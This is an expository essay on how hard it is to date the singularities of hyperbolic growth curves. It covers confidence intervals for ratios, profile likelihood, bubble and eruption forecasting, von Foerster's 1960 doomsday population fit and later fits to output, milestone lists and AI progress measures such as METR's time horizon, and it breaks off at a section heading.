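Even if a technology follows a hyperbola, its blow-up date is hard to estimate, because the date lies beyond the data and depends on how fast the doubling time is shrinking. The invented technology from earlier, with a doubling time of 4 years in 1960 and 2 years in 2000, has a blow-up date of 2040. The table shows how that date changes if the doubling time in 2000 is slightly different.

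| Doubling time in 2000 | Average fall per year since 1960 | Time left in 2000 | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 years | 24 days | 22 years | 2022 |
| 1.7 years | 21 days | 30 years | 2030 |
| 2.0 years | 18 days | 40 years | 2040 |
| 2.3 years | 16 days | 54 years | 2054 |
| 2.6 years | 13 days | 74 years | 2074 |
| 3.0 years | 9 days | 120 years | 2120 |
| 4.0 years | 0 days | No limit | None |

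An error of 0.3 years in the doubling time for 2000 moves the pole 14 years later if the figure is too high, or 10 years earlier if it is too low. An error of 0.6 years moves it 34 years later or 18 years earlier. The delay is larger because a higher doubling time in 2000 has further to fall and also falls more slowly. As the figure for 2000 approaches 4 years, ε approaches zero and the date of the pole goes to infinity.

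Curves with different critical dates are hard to tell apart in the historical data. The technology improves about 15,000-fold between 1960 and 2000. Among hyperbolas with the same values in those two years, the one with its pole in 2054 is only 17% higher in 1980 than the one with its pole in 2040, and the one with its pole in 2074 is 35% higher. Measurements can disagree by much more than that. Nordhaus's sources differed by up to a factor of three on machines from before 1945.

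### Dividing by a number close to zero

The estimate of 40 years from 2000 to the critical date is the doubling time divided by its yearly decrease, 2/0.05. Such ratios are unreliable when the denominator could be zero.

Suppose the doubling time in 2000 is known to be exactly 2 years, but the yearly fall of 0.05 years has a standard error of 0.02. The 95% range, about two standard errors either way, then runs from 0.01 to 0.09, which gives critical dates from 2022 to 2200. With a standard error of 0.03, the range runs from −0.01 to 0.11. The earliest date is then 2018, but there is no latest date, because the fall could be arbitrarily close to zero.

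According to the guide *Ratios* (2007), confidence limits for a ratio are finite only if the denominator differs significantly from zero. It also cites a theorem that any method unable to produce infinite limits can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. The usual plus-or-minus figure comes from such a method. It turns a 40% standard error in the yearly fall into a 40% standard error in the time left, so the first example becomes 40 years plus or minus 32, or 2008 to 2072. That range omits more than a century of dates that the data allow. The approximate standard errors that Nagy and colleagues gave for their dates have the same flaw, because they cannot show how lopsided the uncertainty is.

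In the second example, the range also includes negative values, for which the doubling time is getting longer. Extending such a line to zero gives a date of 1800 or earlier, when a curve of ever slower growth would have started from nothing. The 95% set therefore contains all dates after 2018 and all dates before 1800. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) distinguishes three cases: an ordinary interval, all values outside a gap (as here), and every possible value. Reporting only "after 2018" leaves out the possibility that there is no future pole.

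### Trying one date at a time

Profile likelihood deals with this problem directly. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a date for the pole, say 2050.
2. Adjust all the other parameters until the curve fits the data as well as it can.
3. Record the likelihood of that fit, then repeat for other dates.
4. Keep every date whose likelihood is at least 15% of the best one.

The remaining dates form an approximate 95% interval. The 15% comes from the chi-squared distribution, which *Driving the Model to Its Limit* also uses to set the cut-off.

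Suppose we know the invented technology's exact level in 1960 and 2000 and have one measurement from 1980, which happens to lie on the true curve. For each assumed date, only one hyperbola passes through the two exact points, so we compare its 1980 value with the measurement. The table gives the likelihood of each date, relative to the best-fitting date, for two sizes of measurement error.

| Assumed pole | Typical error of a factor of 1.65 | Typical error of a factor of 1.28 |
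|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 17% | Under 1% |
| 2020 | 68% | 21% |
| 2040 | 100% | 100% |
| 2074 | 83% | 48% |
| 2100 | 71% | 25% |
| 2200 | 49% | 6% |
| 2500 | 35% | 2% |
| Never (exponential) | 26% | Under 1% |

With the larger error, the interval starts around 2010 and has no upper end. As the assumed date moves towards infinity, the best ε shrinks towards zero and the hyperbola turns into an exponential. The likelihood therefore levels off at the exponential's value of 26%, which is above the 15% cut-off. In general, the interval has an upper end only if the exponential's likelihood is below the cut-off.

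The critical date can remain too uncertain to be useful even when the exponential is rejected. With the smaller error, the exponential is clearly rejected, but the interval for the date still runs from 2019 to 2128. Nagy and colleagues also rejected the exponential but were left with a wide range of dates.

Statisticians call a parameter practically non-identifiable if its profile is flat on one side only. *An in-silico analysis of experimental designs to study ventricular function*, which applies the method to models of the heart, says that more data could solve the problem. In the example, a better measurement for 1980 solves it.

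The interval can also be too narrow. Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016), in *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast*, explain that a profile likelihood treats the re-optimised parameters as if they were known exactly, and they multiply it by a correction factor to account for the information used to estimate them. The simplest case is estimating the variance of the noise. If a curve with seven parameters is fitted to 30 data points, dividing the sum of squared errors by 30 makes the variance 23% too small, so the corrected version divides by 23.

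### When ε could be close to zero

Li and colleagues proved that uncertainty about ε has a strange effect on the average waiting time. Their numbers are again illustrations, not forecasts.

Suppose that a technology grows at 40% a year and that ε is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.1. The wait until the pole is 1/(0.4ε) years, so it is at least 25 years, and the median is 50. There is a 25% chance that it exceeds 100 years and a 2.5% chance that it exceeds 1,000. The pole is certain to come, because ε is above zero, but the expected wait is infinite. Waits between 25 and 250 years add about 58 years to the average, and each further tenfold range adds the same amount.

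The same happens with any continuous distribution of ε whose density at zero is positive. An "expected date" is then meaningless, but the median date and the chance of a pole before a given year are still meaningful. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a published 90% range for the returns ratio r, from 0.727 to 2.094. They chose a log-normal distribution to match this range, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1 and the model has a pole. If there is a pole, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. They do not claim that the published range or the distribution is correct.

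### What stays uncertain when ε is known

If progress comes in random steps, even knowing every parameter would not fix the date. In Li and colleagues' model, each improvement multiplies A by the same factor. The wait for the next improvement is random but gets shorter on average as A grows. With the values from their earlier example, ε = 0.39 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the pole comes after 15.5 to 17.9 months in 90% of cases if each improvement adds 1%. If each improvement doubles A, the range widens to 9.7 to 31.9 months, because random waits average out less over a few large steps than over many small ones.

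As the pole approaches, the uncertainty shrinks in months but stays the same as a fraction of the expected time left. For doubling-sized improvements, the standard deviation is always 37% of that time, which is about 15 months when 40 are left and 1.5 months when 4 are left. The fraction is constant because the process that remains after each improvement is a faster copy of the whole.

Preparations therefore have to start early. Suppose a precaution takes twelve months and should be ready before the pole with 95% probability. In this model, work has to begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months, when the pole is on average almost two years away.

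### How many improvements reveal acceleration

Before dating a pole, an observer must establish that growth is accelerating. Li and colleagues calculated how long this takes under nearly ideal conditions. The observer records the waits between improvements and, after the nth one, decides between two hypotheses. Under the first, improvements arrive at a constant average rate, so growth is exponential. Under the second, each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by a fixed amount ℓ. If each improvement multiplies A by 1 + h, then ℓ = ε log(1 + h).

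After k improvements, the logarithm of the rate has risen by kℓ. The evidence from each wait grows roughly with the square of that rise, so the total grows with ℓ²n³. When ℓ is small, reaching a given error probability takes

ℓ²n³ ≈ 12z²

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

where z is 1.645 for a 5% chance of error under either hypothesis. The first factor is then about 3.19. The table gives the results for the same example.

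| Size of each improvement | n from the formula | Exact n | Growth in A by then | Average time to decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 8 | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 10% | 29 | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 1% | 129 | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |

An observer gets earlier warning when progress comes in smaller improvements, because more of them arrive in the same time. If progress comes in doublings, the observer needs to see nine of them before getting a warning, and by then less than a tenth of the expected wait is left.

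The invented technology accelerates much more gently, with an ε of 0.072. If it improved in doublings, the formula would require about 24 of them. It has completed only 14 by 2000 and reaches 24 around 2015.

Real observers face a harder problem than the observer in the model, who sees every improvement on the day it arrives and knows both the starting rate and ℓ in advance. If the starting rate is unknown, Li and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that the test needs about 1.6 times as many improvements. If ℓ could be any positive number, no fixed n is enough, because a small enough ℓ cannot be distinguished from zero. In the model, the acceleration also begins with the first improvement on record, and the observer decides only once. Someone who repeats the test after every improvement will raise a false alarm more than 5% of the time.

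Counting improvements is difficult too. Li and colleagues mention the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, all from an internal model. Three were withdrawn a day later because of a sign error, and nobody knows how many of the others count as separate advances. Even a perfect test of this kind can show only that growth is faster than exponential, because neither of the two hypotheses it compares is an S-curve, a change of trend or a double exponential.

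### Dating market crashes

Financial researchers have estimated dates like these for decades. The best-known model is the one that Sornette and others developed for stock-market bubbles, in which rising prices attract buyers who push prices up further. It describes the price up to a critical date tc:

log price = a + b (tc − t)^m + c (tc − t)^m cos(ω log(tc − t) − φ)

In practice, m lies between about 0.1 and 0.9, and b is negative. The price then stays finite at tc, but its growth rate becomes infinite. In the model, tc is the most probable end of the bubble, whether in a crash or in a gentler change of trend. The cosine adds oscillations that speed up as tc approaches. At a typical ω of 6.35, the time left until tc shrinks by a factor of 2.7 from one peak to the next.

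Supporters of the model consider these oscillations essential for finding the date. *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, a reply to one of the model's critics, concedes that power-law estimates are very sensitive to noise and to how far the data are from tc. It argues that a fit can "lock-in" on the oscillations, and it defends predictions based on data that ended at most a few months before the critical date. But the hyperbolas for storage and computing contain no oscillations, and their data usually stop decades before the pole.

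Even with the oscillations, the critical date, tc, is poorly determined. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, fitted the model to the Hong Kong stock index before its 1987 crash. The quality of the fit was at least a billion times more sensitive to some combinations of parameters than to others, and tc was among the least constrained parameters because changes in φ and ω can largely offset a change in it. Without the oscillations, the estimate of tc was slightly less precise, so they attribute the difficulty to fitting a curve with a singularity.

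Brée and colleagues then generated 1,000 artificial price series from the model itself, with noise like that of the 1987 data. The average of the estimated dates was correct from about 60 trading days before the crash. But a forecaster has only one series, and the standard deviation of a single estimate was about half the time left before the crash. With 100 days to go, the 95% range runs from tomorrow to 200 days away.

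Brée and colleagues seem to have made a mistake in their 80% range. They give it as a third of the time left in either direction, or 67 to 133 days, which would cover only about half of the cases. With a standard deviation of 50 days, an 80% range runs from 36 to 164 days. The correction strengthens their conclusion that the 80% windows in published predictions were probably too narrow. Forecasters had produced those windows by refitting the model with different starting and ending dates. As Brée and colleagues point out, the spread of the results shows that tc is unstable but need not match the true uncertainty.

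Brée and colleagues also checked supporters' claim that the model gives few false alarms. The claim rested on five bubbles that supporters had identified in the American S&P 500 index between 1950 and 2008, all of which came before well-known crashes. They defined a crash as a fall in the index of more than 15% within 12 weeks, and found 12. Only two of these followed one of the five bubbles. Not every crash follows a bubble, so the ten crashes that the model missed matter less than the three bubbles that, by this definition, no crash followed.

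In *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model* (2011), Sornette, Woodard and colleagues maintained that the model had worked for a large variety of bubbles and attributed several of the disputes to how rapidly the literature had developed. Five years later, Filimonov and colleagues, including Sornette, acknowledged that estimates of the critical time tc were "in general quite unstable".

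Their own example is the Shanghai stock index, which rose by about 150% in a year and peaked on 12 June 2015. Using the 180 days up to the peak, they found two dates that fitted almost equally well, 18 June and about 8 July. The July date was only 1.56 times as likely as the June one. Past experience with the model would also have favoured July, since the oscillations in the June fit were slower than usual, but the June date was closer to the actual peak.

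### Dating eruptions and landslides

Geologists use a similar technique, the failure forecast method, for volcanoes and landslides. The ground often moves faster and faster as a slope or the rock above a magma chamber gives way. Geologists plot 1 divided by the speed and extend the line to zero, as Nagy and colleagues did with doubling times.

*Probabilistic enhancement of the Failure Forecast Method using a stochastic differential equation* (2018) tested three versions of the method on past eruptions. One early forecast had an uncertainty range from 89 days before the central estimate to 384 days after it. Ten days before an eruption, the same version gave a much more useful range, from 6 days before to 11 days after, but the error was still about as large as the time left.

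Another version gave a range of only 18 days before to 17 days after in the early case, but it tended to be right only when the eruption was close. Choosing it for its narrow range would have been a mistake. These ranges describe individual eruptions, so they do not measure how often such forecasts succeed.

Forecasts for a volcano that has not yet erupted can differ even more. *First application of the failure forecast method* (2020) estimated the chance of failure at Campi Flegrei, near Naples, from nine years of satellite measurements of ground movement. The chance of failure within five years was 31–36% in one group of estimates, 6–12% in another and at most 0.4% in a third. Within 25 years, it ranged from 22% to 94%. The paper also warns that the ground movement could slow down or suddenly speed up, which would change all these figures.

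A critical date is easier to estimate for a volcano than for computing speeds. Geologists know that rock can fail and have seen other volcanoes erupt, whereas nobody has seen a technology reach its pole. Geologists also get new measurements every day.

### When the curve itself is wrong

All of these error bars assume that the chosen curve is right. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025), hyperbolas fitted to two lists of milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way to the emergence of democracy, have poles in 2029 and 2027. The closeness of these dates does not make them reliable, because Bellina and colleagues derive the hyperbola as a continuous approximation to a stepwise model that is finite at every date. They warn that the two versions diverge near the pole, so the fitted values cannot be used for long-term prediction. More data would narrow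 the error bars around 2029 without making a pole there any more likely.

### A checklist for published dates

1. **Distance.** Compare the time left with the published error. An error much smaller than the time left needs a special justification, since crash and eruption forecasts rarely do that well.
2. **Shape.** Look for a longer range on the late side. A symmetrical plus-or-minus figure probably comes from a shortcut.
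3. **No pole.** Check whether the fit allowed ε to be zero or negative, and how probable those values were.
4. **Average or median.** Ignore an average date if ε could be close to zero.
5. **Sensitivity.** Change the latest doubling time by 15% and recalculate the date.
6. **Noise.** Find out whether the errors could be correlated, and whether the interval comes from a likelihood or only from refitting with different starting dates.
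7. **Rivals.** See how well a double exponential and a piecewise exponential fit the same data.
8. **Track record.** Ask what the method would have predicted from the first half of the data.

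## Earlier predicted dates and what happened to them

The best-known blow-up date, Friday, 13 November 2026, has passed with about 8.3 billion people on Earth. It is a useful case because the curve that predicted it fitted nearly two thousand years of data and then stayed close to the actual population for another three decades.

### The doomsday equation

Many population models assume that crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that people might be different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population could then protect its members better and grow faster. They made the growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the number of people. This is the power law from the first section with ε = 1/k, and its solution is

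N = K / (tc − t)^k

They collected 24 estimates of world population, starting from the time of Christ, and fitted the curve by least squares:

- tc = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%. The value of k makes ε about 1.01, so doubling the population roughly doubles its growth rate.

A date of 2026.87 falls in the middle of November, but the stated error runs from May 2021 to May 2032. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, Gibbs (2026) interviewed the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who said that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers to find out how seriously he had meant the article. He reports in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) that von Foerster had trained as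 a magician, and that an early plan was for humanity to "choke" to death on the day. In the published version, people are "squeezed to death".

One of the published formulas seems to contain a mistake. By the doubling formula from the first section, the next doubling on this curve takes 0.503 times the remaining time, but the article gives 0.445. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives doubling times of about 30 years for 1960 and five years for 2016, which match the 0.445 figure but should be 34 and 5.5 years.

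Von Foerster and colleagues also claimed that their method would have worked long before 1960. They said Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years using the evidence of his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own accuracy at about ten years. These errors are about a quarter of the time left until the predicted date for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about a seventh for Napoleon and the 1960 estimate. But they only measure how closely the earlier fits would have agreed with the 1960 fit, and successive fits can settle on a date even if nothing happens then.

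### What the population did instead

The table compares the curve with current United Nations estimates. The growth figures are yearly averages since the row above.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Real population (billions) | Growth on the curve | Real growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
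| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 8.9% | 1.2% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 26% | 0.9% |

*Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (MacEachern, SciTechDaily, 2026) says the population began to fall behind the predicted curve in about 1993. Current estimates put this a year or so later. Until then the population was above the curve, by about 13% in 1970.

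The growth rates had stopped fitting the curve much earlier. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* gives a peak of about 2.3% a year in 1963, three years after the original article appeared. A hyperbola requires the rate to keep rising, and by the 1980s real growth was clearly too slow. This didn't show in the total population for another decade because the total had started above the curve. Plotting doubling times, as Nagy and colleagues later did for computers, would have revealed the failure about ten years sooner than plotting total population.

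Growth slowed because women had fewer children, as contraception became easier to get, more women went to school and took paid work, and more families moved to cities. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation, but the criticism is a little unfair because the article made its date conditional on the population continuing to grow as it had for two millennia. Von Foerster and colleagues also ended by recommending that people cut the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. The population is still growing, partly because people live longer, and the United Nations expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

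So the condition failed, and nothing in the fit could have shown that it was about to. The error of 5.5 years reflects how well 24 old estimates fix the parameters of a hyperbola, not the chance that families would change their behaviour. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) reports the demographer Peter McDonald's view that fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead, and the predicted date was 66 years ahead.

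When a predicted date fails, it is easy to fit a later one. *End of the world in 2026?* suggests that a pole around 2100 with k = 1.17 fits the longer record reasonably well. The fit may look good on a chart covering two thousand years, but its growth rates are wrong. The curve has the population growing by 0.8% in 1960 and 1.6% in 2025, whereas the real rate fell from about 2% in the 1960s to less than 1%. Moving the pole later reduces the error in recent totals, but the growth rate of any such hyperbola still rises over time.

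### Dates from economic output

Others fitted similar curves to the same population and to the world economy. In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner fixed k at exactly 1 and got a population pole in 2025. Andrey Korotayev, Artemy Malkov and Daria Khaltourina, who model long-run history mathematically, published a fit in 2006 to estimates of world output from the year 1 to 1973. Their curve has the form

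output = C / (2005 − t)²

with C a constant. Output per head becomes infinite in 2005 too, because the population curve is still finite then.

The annual growth rate on this curve is 2 divided by the number of years left until 2005. That gives 6% in 1973, close to the real figure at the height of the post-war boom, and 20% in 1995, when the world economy was growing by about 3%. In 2005 the economy grew by roughly 4%. The data series ended just before the oil crisis, so its last years covered the fastest growth in history.

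The two dates are also inconsistent. Bellina and colleagues assume that output grows at a rate proportional to the population. If the population follows a hyperbola with a pole in 2027, output must also have its pole in 2027, whatever the constants. The fit puts output's pole in 2005, so the output curve, the population curve or the assumed link between them is wrong. Someone who fits each series separately can miss this, even if both fits are good.

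In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (2001), Johansen and Sornette fitted power laws to population, world output and stock indices. Some versions included the accelerating oscillations of Sornette's bubble model. They concluded that the population and the economy shared a critical date of 2052, plus or minus ten years. They knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, but interpreted the slowdown as the rounding-off that physicists expect near a critical point in a finite system, and as a sign that the change of regime had already begun.

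This makes the date hard to refute. If growth had kept speeding up, that would have supported the pole, and when growth slowed, they counted that as the transition. The prediction would be better if they had said how much slowing, and how early, would count against it. A simple hyperbola with ε = 1 and a pole in 2052 gives population growth of nearly 4% a year in 2025, more than four times the real rate.

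### Roodman's distribution of dates

All these authors fitted a smooth curve and treated the scatter around it as error. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman instead modeled randomness as part of the growth itself, using estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces) from 10,000 BC to 2019.

His model starts close to the power law, with ε at roughly 0.55, but adds a random shock to the economy at every moment. The shocks have lasting effects because the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If output grows by 3% a year, the pole is 61 years away. A windfall that raises output by 20% also raises the growth rate and shortens the wait to 55 years, while a 20% loss lengthens it to 69.

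The first section showed that A^(−ε) falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the pole. With shocks, the line becomes a jagged path that drifts downwards, and the pole comes whenever the path first touches zero. Each run of the model therefore gives a different date. The procedure is roughly this:

1. For each gap between two data points, calculate how probable the later value was, given the earlier one.
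2. Choose the parameters that make the whole sequence as probable as possible.
3. Start from output in 2019 and work out how the possible futures spread.
4. Record the date at which each becomes infinite, if it does.

The median date was 2047. Roodman did not expect output to become infinite. He took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable over the long run than its steady recent growth suggests.

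A distribution shows uncertainty that a single date hides, but it depends just as much on the growth rule. On a smooth hyperbola with ε = 0.55, a pole 28 years after 2019 requires growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but actual growth was under 3%. The model can put the pole so close because it bases expected growth on the size of the economy, not on its recent growth rate. It treats half a century of slower growth than the rule implies as chance, with no reason to continue. If the rule changed in the 1970s, as it did for population, the slow growth will continue and the median date is too early.

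### Counting milestones

The dates closest to the present come from lists of great events. Kurzweil used such lists in his 2005 book, and the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled another independently. Korotayev reanalysed both in 2018, in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. He took 1 divided by the gap between neighbouring events as the rate of change and fitted a hyperbola to it. In the form that Bellina and colleagues give, the milestones per year are

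- Kurzweil's list: 2.054 / (2029 − t)
- Panov's list: 1.886 / (2027 − t)

On the first curve, milestones are about 500 years apart in the year 1000, 63 in 1900 and 14 in 2000.

The dates lie close to the population pole of 1960, which some writers take as a sign of one process behind all three. Bellina and colleagues think this is a mistake, because the hyperbola describes the number of people but only the rate of milestones, whose number grows like a logarithm. On Kurzweil's list, just 47 milestones fall between ten billion years before the pole and one year before it.

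A simpler explanation for the shape is that people know more about recent history and divide it more finely. Suppose a historian picks events from 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 years ago, and so on, halving the distance each time. The gaps between events also halve, so the rate of change follows a perfect hyperbola whose pole is the date of writing. On the two fitted curves, each gap takes up about 40% of the time left before the pole, close to the 50% in this example.

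The agreement between the lists is therefore weak evidence, because their compilers worked within a few years of each other and largely shared a view of what mattered. The twenty or thirty years between a list's compilation and its pole are also tiny on a scale of billions of years, so only the last few events can fix the date. A better test would be to fit lists compiled in 1800 or 1900. If their poles also fall soon after the lists were compiled, the pole comes from the way people make lists.

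Theodore Modis compiled a list of 28 milestones that was one of Kurzweil's sources. In *Links between entropy, complexity, and the technological singularity* (2022), he reported that five more milestones should have appeared by then if the acceleration had continued, but that he had seen none. Korotayev's hyperbola for Kurzweil's list predicts fewer, with about three between 2000 and the start of 2022, and five by November 2026.

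Modis's report is weak evidence against the curve. He decides what qualifies as a milestone, and he has long argued that change follows an S-curve, on which he expects the next milestone around 2033. Someone else could easily count the smartphone, gene editing and the chatbot as milestones. Nobody set the standard in advance, so the list can neither pass nor clearly fail. Korotayev himself thinks the pole probably marks the point where change begins to slow, and does not expect an explosion there.

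| Authors | Data | Method | Date | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | World population, 24 estimates | Hyperbola | November 2026, ± 5.5 years | Passed; growth had slowed since the 1960s |
| Von Hoerner | World population | Hyperbola with k = 1 | 2025 | Passed |
| Korotayev, Malkov and Khaltourina | World output, years 1–1973 | Squared hyperbola | 2005 | Passed; the economy grew by about 4% |
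| Johansen and Sornette | Population, output, stock indices | Power laws, some with oscillations | 2052 ± 10 | Open, but population growth is far below the simple curve |
| Roodman | World output, 10,000 BC–2019 | Power law with random shocks | Median 2047 | Open; growth is well below the rule |
| Korotayev | Panov's milestones | Hyperbola for the rate | 2027 | Open |
| Korotayev | Kurzweil's milestones | Hyperbola for the rate | 2029 | Open; Modis found no new milestones by 2022 |

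### Did computers take over?

The date predicted in 1960 may still be roughly right if the hyperbola describes something broader than population. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen has argued that population growth, with its feedback between people and ideas, was only one stage of a longer acceleration. In his account, when families became smaller, computers and networks began to supply the extra thinking that had previously come from new births.

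Some supporters have proposed adding the computing power of all human brains to that of all machines and testing whether the total follows a hyperbola. Most of what a brain does adds nothing to knowledge, so one person might count for no more than a smartphone. The relative weight of brains and machines would be estimated from the fit. Supporters also point out that the predicted date was 66 years away in 1960. Today's guesses for a technological singularity run from about 2030 to 2100, or 70 to 140 years after 1960, so the old forecast would be wrong by slightly more than a factor of two at worst.

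The last argument compares one forecast with other forecasts. Its test is also very easy to pass, since any date between 1993 and 2092 would be within a factor of two.

The proposed test is better, and we can try a rough version of it. The machines have to make up the difference between the curve and the real population. Until about 1994 there was no difference to make up, although the hand-over is supposed to have begun in the 1960s or 1970s. After that, the machines would have had to do the work of this many people:

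| Year | Missing people (billions) |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.7 |
| 2007 | 2.5 |
| 2010 | 3.9 |
| 2020 | 18.7 |
| 2025 | 88 |

No fixed exchange rate between computing power and people keeps the total on the old curve. By Hilbert and López's figures, general-purpose computing doubled about every 1.6 years between 2000 and 2007, a roughly 20-fold increase. If the machines of 2000 were worth 0.7 billion people, those of 2007 were worth about 15 billion, six times too many for the curve. If the rate is set to fit 2025 instead, Epoch AI's estimate of 2.3-fold annual growth for Nvidia's chips would make the machines of 2020 worth only 1.4 billion people, when matching the curve would take 18.7 billion. These series cover different machines, but the mismatch is too large for that to matter much.

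The exchange rate could plausibly change over time, perhaps because each additional computer helps less than the last. But a supporter of the model who can freely choose the rate for each year can make any growing series fit any curve, so the fit no longer tests the model.

The argument also gives no reason to expect the same date if the mechanism changes. The growth rate and ε together determine the date, and both depend on the feedback loop driving the growth. Births and food set them for population, while chip design, investment and software would set them for computers. The new loop could have a pole in 2040, in 2200 or not at all, so a match with the old date would be a coincidence.

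To make the hand-over argument testable, its supporters would have to choose the exchange rate from independent evidence and name a product of this thinking, such as new technology or output per worker. If machines replaced the missing people, growth in that product should have kept speeding up after 1970. On the old curve, it would have reached about 6% a year in 2010 and over 50% in 2025. If growth instead stayed level or slowed while computing power multiplied, that would count against the argument.

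Evidence up to the mid-2010s mostly counts against an acceleration. Nordhaus tested American productivity and found none. In the American patent record that Bellina and colleagues analysed, the fastest growth ended around 1860 and ordinary exponential growth followed. Productivity and patents are both imperfect measures of new knowledge, since productivity leaves out much of what people get for free and patent offices change their rules. A later acceleration would not restore the 1960 date, because any critical date would have to be estimated from the new data.

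## Fits to measures of AI progress

People have already used data on AI to estimate new dates for the singularity. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen (2026) fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress and got a Tuesday in 2034. The article is partly a joke and has a countdown to the millisecond, but Pedersen explains the method openly enough for readers to see where the date comes from.

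### A Tuesday in 2034

The five measures are scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam for language models), the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the time between major releases, the share of code that AI writes, and the number of research papers on "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that appear in models without anyone having planned them. Pedersen fitted the same kind of curve to each:

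y = k / (tc − t) + c

All five series share the blow-up date tc, but each has its own k and c. The first term is a hyperbola with ε fixed at 1.

When Pedersen fitted all five series together, the fit kept improving as tc moved further into the future, so the "best" date was always the last one in the search range. This happened because a straight line fitted four of the five series best, and a hyperbola is almost straight when tc is far away. Over five years of data, the hyperbola's slope rises 2.6-fold if tc is eight years after the last data point, but by only 1% if tc is 995 years after it.

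Only the count of papers had a best-fit date of its own, the Tuesday in 2034. Removing the papers moves the date back to the edge of the search range, while removing any other single measure leaves it unchanged. After a reader pointed out that three of the MMLU scores were wrong, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond.

Even the number of papers may not be growing hyperbolically, because the hyperbola was compared only with a straight line, and an exponential also bends upwards. The second derivative of an exponential divided by its first is its continuous growth rate, g. For Pedersen's hyperbola, the same ratio is 2 divided by the time left before the pole, so the two curves bend equally when the time left is 2/g. Fitting the hyperbola to a paper count that grew exponentially at a continuous rate of 40% a year would therefore put a pole roughly five years after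 the middle of the record, although an exponential has no pole.

Pedersen concludes that only human excitement is accelerating and that the machines are improving at a constant rate, but the second claim doesn't follow from the fits. Pedersen took the logarithm of text per dollar before fitting it, so a straight line means exponential growth. MMLU scores and the share of code cannot exceed 100%, so they could never have had a pole. If the gaps between releases shrink linearly, the number of releases per year follows a hyperbola and becomes infinite when the gap reaches zero.

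### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a measure without such a ceiling. Its staff time skilled people on a large set of software and research tasks and then give the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures:

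chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With b = 1, a model with a one-hour horizon completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and the model itself may take much less or much more time to do them.

The horizon has grown very fast, but its doubling time depends on where the fit begins. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these figures for data up to January 2026:

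| Models released since | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days |
| 2023 | 131 days |
| 2024 | 89 days |

One could estimate a pole by placing each doubling time at the middle of its period and extending a line through two of them to zero, as with Gray's and Nordhaus's figures for computing. The doubling times since 2019 and since 2023 give a pole in mid-2028. Those since 2019 and since 2024 give early 2027, and those since 2023 and since 2024 give early 2026, which has passed.

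The three periods overlap, though, so a single change of pace could produce all three figures and make the doubling time seem to shrink steadily. Suppose horizons doubled every 279 days until the end of 2023 and every 89 days after that, with models spread evenly over time. A straight line fitted to the horizons on a logarithmic chart would then give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 108 since 2023 and 89 since 2024.

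Part of the change may also come from the measurements. METR replaced some of its tasks in January 2026. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old set of tasks and 131 days on the new set. The two sets of models differ slightly, which could explain some of the gap. METR also kept the old estimates for the three earliest models, so its longest trend combines results from both sets of tasks.

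In March 2026 METR made a further correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At 89 days per doubling, a 20% cut equals 29 days of growth. This hardly affects the broad trend, but it matters for measuring how the doubling time is changing.

### Too few long tasks

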